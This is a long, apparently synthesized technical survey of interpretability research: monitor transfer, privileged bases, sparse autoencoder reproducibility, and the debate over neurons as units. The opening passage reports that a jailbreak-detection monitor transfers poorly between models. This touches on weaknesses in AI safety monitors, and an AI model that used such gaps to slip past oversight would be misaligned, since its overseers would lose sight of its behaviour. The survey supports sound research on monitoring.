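| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Most of the monitors transfer well, but the one for jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules) loses most of its value. The theorem doesn't guarantee that monitors will transfer, because it assumes the two sets of readings match exactly.

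The models also share structure that the probes don't measure. Lee and Kondor used a different set of eight probes to try to transfer a monitor for privacy violations, whose direction was almost entirely outside the part of the activations that those probes measure. It scored 0.677 on Mistral, compared with 0.929 when they aligned the whole activations. They regard the lower score as a useful warning, because someone without labels for Mistral couldn't check the higher one. However, the method discards a monitor that would have worked.

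### Why neurons have a special status

So far, any invertible change of coordinates has been harmless, because only a linear readout followed. This no longer holds when a neuron's nonlinear function follows. For example, applying ReLU to each number turns the activations (2, −3) and (1, −3) into (2, 0) and (1, 0), which are still different. If we first add the second number to the first, the activations become (−1, −3) and (−2, −3), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0), so no later layer can recover the difference.

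Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes are harmless. A change A is harmless for a function σ if applying A before σ has the same effect as applying some matrix B after it, so that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

| Function applied to each neuron | Harmless changes |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible change |
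| ReLU | Reordering the neurons, and multiplying each by a positive number |
| A power, such as x² | Reordering, and multiplying each by any number except zero |
| Sigmoid | Reordering only |

So in a ReLU layer, "some neuron encodes X" stays true under every harmless change, while "neuron 12 encodes X" depends on how the network orders its neurons. The size of a neuron's activation is also arbitrary, since the next layer can divide by whatever factor the neuron was multiplied by. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows how similar rescaling can mislead researchers who rank a network's components by gradient size. If a component multiplies by two weight matrices in turn, multiplying one matrix by c and dividing the other by c changes the component's gradients but not its output. Choosing a different c for each component can therefore produce any ranking.

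This special status doesn't make networks with the same design use the same neurons. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another trained from different random weights. When an arbitrary linear map connected the halves, the combined network was almost as accurate as the originals. When they allowed only reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons, accuracy fell at most layers by up to about 10 percentage points. Much, but not all, of the difference between the two networks was therefore in the order and scale of their neurons.

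The choice of function can also affect what a network learns. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, trained networks to reproduce their inputs and changed only this function. One version applied tanh to each neuron separately. The other applied it to the length of the whole activation and left its direction alone:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖

With the first version, activations tended to form clusters arranged around the neurons' axes. With the second, which treats all directions alike, they stayed spread out. Bird suggests that interpretable neurons may be partly due to this design choice. Neither result shows that each neuron encodes one feature.

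### Coordinates between the layers

In a transformer, the neurons' special status doesn't extend to the residual stream. *SliceGPT* (2024) explains that we can rotate the stream without changing the model's output if we also adjust the weights that read from it and write to it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the adjusted weights undo the rotation before the neurons' nonlinear function and restore it afterwards, so the neurons never see it. The allowed changes are rotations and reflections, because the model repeatedly divides the stream by a measure of its length. (Some models also subtract the average of the numbers, which singles out one direction, but we can move that step into the neighbouring weights.)

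Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested whether the stream's coordinates are arbitrary in a model with 200 million weights. Rotating the whole model at random barely changed its loss, but the coordinates did not look arbitrary. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If the coordinates were arbitrary, a large feature should be spread thinly over all of them.

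To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, but the extreme values now appeared in the coordinates the layers used, not those of the stream. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the coordinates as special. In support of this explanation, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* later reported that a small language model trained with plain gradient descent had no special coordinates in its stream. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) tested both algorithms directly on a simpler problem. A rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but had no effect on plain gradient descent.

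A striking coordinate in the stream may therefore reflect how the model was trained and play no special part in its computation. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found further signs of this freedom in 12-layer language models. Two models that differed only in their random seed had matching readouts, but in the earlier layers their directions for concepts were no more alike than unrelated directions. When Oskin chose a set of axes at random before training, the model adopted them and performed no worse.

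### Symmetries among the test stimuli

To compare networks without matching their coordinates, researchers often show each network the same stimuli and compute the dot product of its activations for each pair of stimuli. These dot products form a similarity matrix that doesn't change when the activations are rotated, so different matrices seem to indicate different representations. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show that a symmetry in the stimuli can allow two networks to have different matrices and still perform equally well.

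Their simplest example has four neurons that respond to an angle x:

hᵢ(x) = ReLU(cos(x − θᵢ))

The preferred angles θᵢ are 90° apart, starting from an arbitrary offset φ. The offset changes how the network responds to stimuli at 0° and 90°:

| Offset φ | Response to 0° | Response to 90° | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 0.5 |

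Each stimulus seems to have its own neuron with the first offset, while the neurons seem to mix the stimuli with the second. But a linear readout recovers the angle perfectly in both cases, because h₁ − h₃ = cos(x − φ) and h₂ − h₄ = sin(x − φ). No linear map connects the two sets of activations over the whole circle. This is consistent with the linear-head theorem, whose third assumption fails here because the readout has only two independent rows for four neurons.

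Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the offset doesn't affect performance if all angles are equally common and the task treats them alike. If 0° and 90° had a special meaning in the task, the offset would matter and the similarity matrix should reflect it.

The effect also appears in networks that learn from images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten character, and estimated each network's offset. The similarity between a network's representations of two test stimuli correlated strongly with the absolute size of its offset (0.76), but its reconstruction error did not (0.03). CKA, a standard score for comparing similarity matrices, fell as the difference between two networks' offsets grew (a correlation of −0.91). Someone using CKA would have concluded that many of these networks represented the images differently,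 although they did the task equally well.

More neurons reduce the problem: in the ring example, the similarity can vary by 0.5 with 4 neurons but only by about 0.025 with 16. However, the variation returns if each neuron responds to a narrower range of angles, and training can leave few neurons in use. When the researchers penalised activity in networks with 15 neurons, all but 4 became inactive. A comparison that ignored the offset would have to account for the symmetry. That generally requires knowing what the symmetry is, and researchers often don't know this for natural images or text.

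## Learned dictionaries of features and why training runs disagree

The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are largely arbitrary, so researchers can't list a model's features by reading off one per coordinate. Instead, they train sparse autoencoders to find the features' directions, without having to name the features in advance. Two training runs on the same activations often find different directions. If every run found the same ones, those directions would be good candidates for the units in which the network stores its features.

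### Three features in two dimensions

Sparse autoencoders are designed for networks with superposition, where features outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in a layer of only two numbers. The features' directions are 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each feature has a strength of zero or more, and the activation is the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its own strength. This effect is known as interference. Applying ReLU to the readings sometimes removes it:

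| Strengths | Activation | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers a single active feature exactly, but it recovers two active features at half strength. Three equally strong features produce the same activation as none, so no decoder could recover them. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

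### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a trained network, nobody knows the directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder has to learn them from a large sample of activations. For an activation x, it computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which gives a strength for every entry in the dictionary. The function σ makes most of these strengths zero. In the simplest version it is ReLU, while a TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest strengths. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the entries' directions (the columns of W_dec), each multiplied by its strength. Training lowers

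loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the ReLU version, S(f) is the sum of the strengths, and λ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted relative to accuracy. TopK limits the number of active entries directly, so it doesn't need the second term.

Researchers often call each entry, or its direction, a "feature", although the autoencoder may have learned an entry that doesn't match anything the network represents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say the entries of a true dictionary would have to be unique, complete (leaving nothing out) and atomic (impossible to split further).

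### Different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether the learned dictionary is unique. They trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two directions). They counted an entry as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of about 45° or less.

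Two dictionaries of 32,768 entries, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

These percentages depend on how the autoencoder is built and trained. The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active entries, and rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders agreed more than TopK ones. Shi and colleagues note that Leask and colleagues found a match for 94% of entries between two small dictionaries of 3,072 entries, using a looser test that compared only decoder directions.

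Some entries that appeared in only one dictionary had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder would probably have missed this feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

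A good description is weak evidence that a dictionary entry reflects something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the reconstructions and automatically written descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models. Probes can also score well on random networks.

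### Different sizes

To test whether dictionaries are complete, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for one layer of GPT-2 Small. In a dictionary with 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary with 768, including an entry for the phrase "make sure". Adding entries like these to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information.

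They also tested whether the entries of a large dictionary are atomic, by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. This "meta" autoencoder had 2,304 entries, used about four for each direction, and explained 55% of the variance. It broke down an entry for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Shi and colleagues point out that this experiment concerns only the dictionary's weights. It doesn't test whether GPT-2 uses "Einstein" or its parts as the basic unit.

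The sparsity penalty can lead large dictionaries to combine features. Suppose a network stores three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one entry for each colour and each shape needs two active entries to represent a blue square. A dictionary with an entry for each of the nine combinations needs only one, so its penalty is lower even if the network stores colour and shape separately.

The penalty can also leave gaps in an entry that otherwise looks correct, a problem called absorption. In a version of Shi and colleagues' example, a network stores "starts with S" along a direction a and "is the word *short*" along a direction b, at right angles to a. Both directions have length 1. The activation for "sun" is then a, and for "short" it is a + b. Two dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly:

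| Directions in the dictionary | "sun" | "short" | Penalty for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 × a | 1 × a + 1 × b | 2 |
| a and (a + b)/√2 | 1 × a | √2 × (a + b)/√2 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has the lower penalty, but its entry for "starts with S" is inactive for "short". Shi and colleagues report the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, where an entry for words that start with S stays inactive on "short" and an entry for that word activates instead. Training longer or from more seeds wouldn't fix this, because the wrong dictionary scores better on the training objective.

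### What the unstable entries have in common

Paulo and Belrose's results leave open whether two dictionaries contain different information or describe the same information with different directions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. For each entry in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained an entry with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of entries were stable and 10% unstable.

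The unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to the form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions but only 11.3% of those for stable entries. Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each kind mattered by removing entries, with four unstable ones removed for every stable one to allow for the difference in activity. Removing the unstable entries still had much less effect on both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions.

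This is reassuring for studies of how a model usually behaves, but an average over ordinary text can't show whether a rare entry matters a lot on the few inputs that activate it.

The individual directions changed from seed to seed, but they spanned much the same space. The main directions of variation among one dictionary's unstable entries described another dictionary's unstable entries almost as well as that dictionary's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues explain this with an artificial dataset of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but an entry for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They recovered the plane but not the original directions in it. An activation in a plane can be the sum of many different pairs of directions,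 so the data give little reason to prefer one set over another.

The same thing may happen in GPT-2, but the evidence is less clear. The unstable entries had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's 768, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The unstable entries' space is therefore far larger than a plane, and two spaces of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their example doesn't prove every unstable entry arises this way.

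They also compared types of autoencoder. JumpReLU, in the last row, is a variant that learns a separate threshold for each entry.

| Autoencoder | Average active entries | Variance explained (%) | Unstable (%) | Stable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 5.3 | 61.9 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 9.8 | 52.2 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 3.4 | 62.0 |

The most stable type of dictionary reconstructs the activations least well. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries of several TopK dictionaries, built a new dictionary from the entries that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary was more stable than the originals, yet reconstructed the activations nearly as well.

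When GPT-2's weights were random, automatic descriptions could still score well, but the share of stable dictionary entries fell sharply, leaving mostly unstable ones. Agreement between seeds is therefore better evidence of learned structure than a convincing description, provided the runs are independent. Shi and colleagues mention one method that appeared stable because every run started with the same dictionary.

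### When a dictionary is identifiable

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when different training runs must agree. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data give almost the same directions and strengths, apart from order and sign.

They prove that agreement on the directions is not enough. Suppose that two autoencoders have learned the same four directions, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and that each may use two at a time. The activation (1.4, 1.4) then has two perfect descriptions:

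1.4 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 1)

1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8)

The training objective of a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 doesn't favor either dictionary, so the two autoencoders could have entirely different active features for the same input.

Nelson and colleagues then prove that both the directions and the strengths are nearly identifiable under four conditions:

1. **Accurate reconstruction.** Both autoencoders have a small error on essentially every input.
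2. **Distinct directions.** Take all the entries that are active on either of two inputs. For any strengths z on those entries, the squared length of the sum Dz, where D is the table of directions, must be between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖². If the directions are exactly at right angles, δ is 0. In the example above, the strengths 1.4, 1.4, −1 and −1 add up to nothing, so δ would have to be at least 1.
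3. **Varied combinations.** Any entry must sometimes be the only one that two inputs have in common. Any two entries must also sometimes occur on separate inputs that have no active entries in common.
4. **Varied strengths.** When k entries are active together, their strengths must vary freely enough to fill a region of k dimensions, not just a line or a curve.

The differences between the two autoencoders approach zero as the reconstruction error approaches zero, with everything else fixed. Nelson and colleagues strengthened the fourth condition after work on a computer-checked proof showed their original version was too weak.

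Real activations don't clearly meet these conditions. On Pythia-160M, the most accurate autoencoder that Nelson and colleagues trained had a squared error of 0.148 on activations scaled to length 1, compared with 0.001 on their simplest artificial data. They also measured how far the directions depart from right angles, where 0 is ideal, and got values between 0.11 and 0.18 on Pythia, but this measure is an average and the theorem depends on the worst case.

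The third condition excludes a common kind of feature, one that occurs only when another does. If every input with "is the word *short*" also has "starts with S", no two inputs can share only the first feature. A dictionary that gives each of these features its own entry therefore fails the condition, even if the network stores them separately. The fourth condition can hold only approximately for language models, because text consists of discrete tokens. Nelson and colleagues regard serious violations of it as pathological, but representing the weekdays as an exact circle would be a serious violation, because the circle's two coordinates vary only along a curve.

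The disagreement between runs is therefore compatible with the theorem. With the best autoencoder on the simplest artificial data, matched directions had an average similarity of 0.999 across runs. The overlap between the sets of active entries (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.997. On Pythia, across four autoencoder designs, the similarity was 0.80 to 0.87 and the overlap was only 0.38 to 0.63.

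### Failures of training and true non-uniqueness

Two runs can disagree because at least one has failed to find the best solution, or because several solutions are equally good. A better training method could fix the first problem but not the second. In principle, we could tell them apart by comparing losses. If the losses differ, the run with the higher loss has failed to find the best solution. If both runs reach the lowest possible loss, the objective doesn't determine a single best dictionary. But for a large autoencoder, nobody knows what the lowest possible loss is.

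In Nelson and colleagues' tests on artificial data, one design learned much the same directions in each run (a similarity of 0.935), but the overlap in active entries was only 0.487. When they kept the directions and replaced the encoder with a standard search algorithm, the overlap rose to 0.914. The dictionaries already contained the information needed for the runs to agree, but the simple encoder had not learned to use it. A new encoder that refines its answer in five steps, trained together with its dictionary, raised the overlap to 0.997.

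The same remedy failed on Pythia, where the five-step encoder reduced the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148 but the overlap fell from 0.526 to 0.375. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining problem is mostly optimisation, though they add that the dictionaries may be too small. Paulo and Belrose also blame the shape of the loss function, which has many local optima where training can get stuck.

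More data alone doesn't eliminate the disagreement between training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. We would expect this plateau if some of the disagreement were true non-uniqueness, as with the features in a plane, but an optimiser that keeps getting stuck would also produce it.

### Tests on known concepts

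Agreement between runs doesn't show whether they have found the intended features. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders find them. They generated sentences from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also control how often two of these properties occurred together, for example by making most of the science sentences positive. They then trained autoencoders on the activations that the sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

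Linear probes trained on the labels matched the concepts better than any autoencoder, until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9. Most dictionary entries responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many entries, and predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten of them. This doesn't prove that the dictionaries were wrong, because the labels describe the sentences, not the network. A model could have ten real features that all relate to sentiment.

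One type of autoencoder worked however strong the correlations were. It learns from the difference between the activations for two sentences that differ in some of their concepts, and earlier theory had shown that this extra information can make the features identifiable.

Mueller and colleagues also set the best entry for each concept to five times its highest natural value and used probes on the last layer to see which concepts changed. The intended concept changed, but so did others. With ReLU autoencoders on Pythia-70M and weakly correlated concepts, the change in the intended concept was on average only 0.29 times the combined change in the others. For TopK autoencoders, it was 0.84 times. The effects of two entries added up, so the side effects did not come from interactions between them. An entry that responds to only one concept can therefore still influence several. But some of the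 side effects may come from pushing the network so far outside its normal range.

### Reproducible dictionaries and the features a network uses

Even if every run produced the same dictionary, that dictionary might not list the features the network uses. The standard objective rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing activations, including parts that have little effect on the output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tried two other objectives on GPT-2 Small. The first, called "end-to-end", trains the autoencoder to preserve the network's output when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The second also trains it to preserve the activations in later layers.

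| Objective | Average active entries | Increase in GPT-2's loss | Similar across seeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the layer | 69.4 | 0.145 | Yes |
| Preserve the output | 27.5 | 0.144 | No |
| Preserve the output and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 | Yes |

The standard autoencoder needed more than twice as many active entries as the end-to-end one to preserve GPT-2's performance equally well. Its dictionary was reproducible, but much of it described structure that made little difference to the output. The end-to-end dictionary changed from seed to seed. It also produced quite different activations in later layers, so the network may have been reaching the same output through different computations.

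The third objective avoided most of these problems, and its dictionary was also reproducible. Many of the directions in that dictionary were close to those in the standard one, but others were very different, so at most one of the two can be the complete list of features that GPT-2 uses at that layer.

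## Whether single neurons are the right units

A network's neurons are the same for everyone who examines it, whereas two dictionaries learned from the same activations can differ. The nonlinear function in a feed-forward layer also acts on each neuron separately, which sets neurons apart from arbitrary directions. Many researchers still stopped treating neurons as the basic units, because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In late 2026 several groups argued that abandoning neurons was a mistake.

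### Why researchers moved away from neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

Superposition seemed to explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. As *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out, a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons can't give each concept its own neuron.

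Two results from 2023 made the neurons of language models look even harder to interpret. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Researchers increasingly turned from single neurons to sparse autoencoders.

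However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other possible causes: nonlinear encodings, combinations of parts that have no feature of their own, and features that are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. As an example of the last, suppose a layer of two neurons stores "cat" along (0.71, 0.71) and "car" along (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds to both, although the layer has as many neurons as features and the directions are at right angles.

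### Cammarata's essay

Nick Cammarata, who worked on both *Zoom In* and the OpenAI project, changed his mind about neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that researchers misread the original evidence and that most neurons are understandable as they are. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

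Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 on the same data with an improved architecture. He found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new network's last layer easy to interpret, while almost none in the original's last layer were interpretable. Because the two networks were the same size, a shortage of neurons can't fully explain why the original's last layer was so hard to interpret. He blames a design that made the later layers "overflow", along with weak tools for studying them.

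Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run short of neurons, the smaller versions should have more of these mixed neurons. Instead, he reports that their neurons covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one has several for particular kinds of car. This is evidence against superposition in these networks, although it rests on his judgement of which things are related.

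The essay also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition. In *Zoom In*, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and the researchers thought the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

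He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily think its triggers were unrelated.

### Neurons with two signs

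For language models, Cammarata counts "neuron poles" instead of neurons. Pythia-1b computes one number for each neuron and applies a nonlinear function to it. Many newer models compute two numbers, a gate g and a second value u. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write the neuron's activation as

a = σ(g)u

In Qwen models, σ is the SiLU function, g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which is close to g when g is large and close to 0 when g is very negative. The layer then adds aw to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector belonging to that neuron. For example:

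| g | u | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.7w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −5.7w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | −0.3w |

A neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations change the residual stream in opposite directions, so it makes sense to study each sign separately, as one "pole" of the neuron. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

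The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the models, tools and criteria all differ. Counting poles also makes neurons look cleaner, since a neuron that was positive for cats and negative for cars would count as one polysemantic neuron but two clean poles.

### Goodfire's measurements

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where each feed-forward layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

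They first tested how many activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons caused a strong activation and which later ones used it, and grouped similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

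Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these estimates into the network in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
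- **Writing.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest to pass. If a neuron responds to Colorado only in passages about skiing, the description "Colorado" would still distinguish those passages from random text nearly every time, because few random passages mention Colorado. A harder test would include passages about Colorado that don't activate the neuron. Simulation is also harder, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token. Passing the writing test is good evidence that a description names something that activates the neuron, but the test can't reveal triggers that the description leaves out.

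The paper covers one model with public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks it reasonable to expect at least some of the work to transfer, but points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques apply to models with unpublished designs.

### What activates a neuron and what it adds

Most earlier work judged a neuron by the texts that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked instead at what a neuron contributes to the output.

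One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted a neuron's output vector using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a vector in a middle layer into words. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one linear map per layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

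Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The estimate depends partly on the lens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that a few very noisy positions can corrupt the lens's average. Even so, the "John" example shows how a neuron can have unrelated triggers but a consistent effect. It is polysemantic when classified by its inputs rather than by the word it promotes. But the evidence doesn't show that the neuron represents a person, because the two Johns are different people.

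Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so they were individually understandable, even though no single neuron stored the whole fact.

### Comparing neurons with learned dictionaries

Neurons could be interpretable and still be worse units than the entries of a learned dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce had already compared the two by building circuits. Their paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), reports that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder entries, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes these neuron circuits as comparable in size and faithfulness to the model to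 circuits built from autoencoder entries. The comparison used relevance patching, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output, so part of neurons' disadvantage in earlier comparisons may have come from the methods used to find circuits.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. They tested 13 transcoders and found that many of the features in their dictionaries were close copies of single neurons, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 for both the input and output directions. In late layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, these "neuron features" made up 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of its activity.

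They also trained transcoders from different random seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the entries that reappeared:

| Entries in the dictionary | Entries found with both seeds | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

Much of what transcoders reliably find was already visible in single neurons. But about half of the reproducible entries in the largest dictionary don't match a single neuron, which is too many to dismiss as accidents of training. Transcoders are trained to imitate a layer made of neurons, so this result may not carry over to dictionaries trained on the residual stream.

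A further experiment shows that the training objective does little to determine the dictionary. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized their transcoders with random directions, 11% of the dictionary entries ended up with an input direction similar to a neuron's (cosine similarity above 0.5). When they used the neurons' own directions instead, 92% did, and training reached the same loss faster. We therefore can't tell from a low loss whether the layer's units are its neurons.

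Neurons and transcoders each did better on some tests. After Shabalin and Piotrowski added a trained linear correction, a small set of strong neurons preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did, but reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Transcoders were much better at finding two-word phrases. In a test of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder entry responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. Yet probes that used neurons scored an average of 0.988 AUROC on the same phrases, so the phrases could be decoded from neurons that mainly responded to something else.

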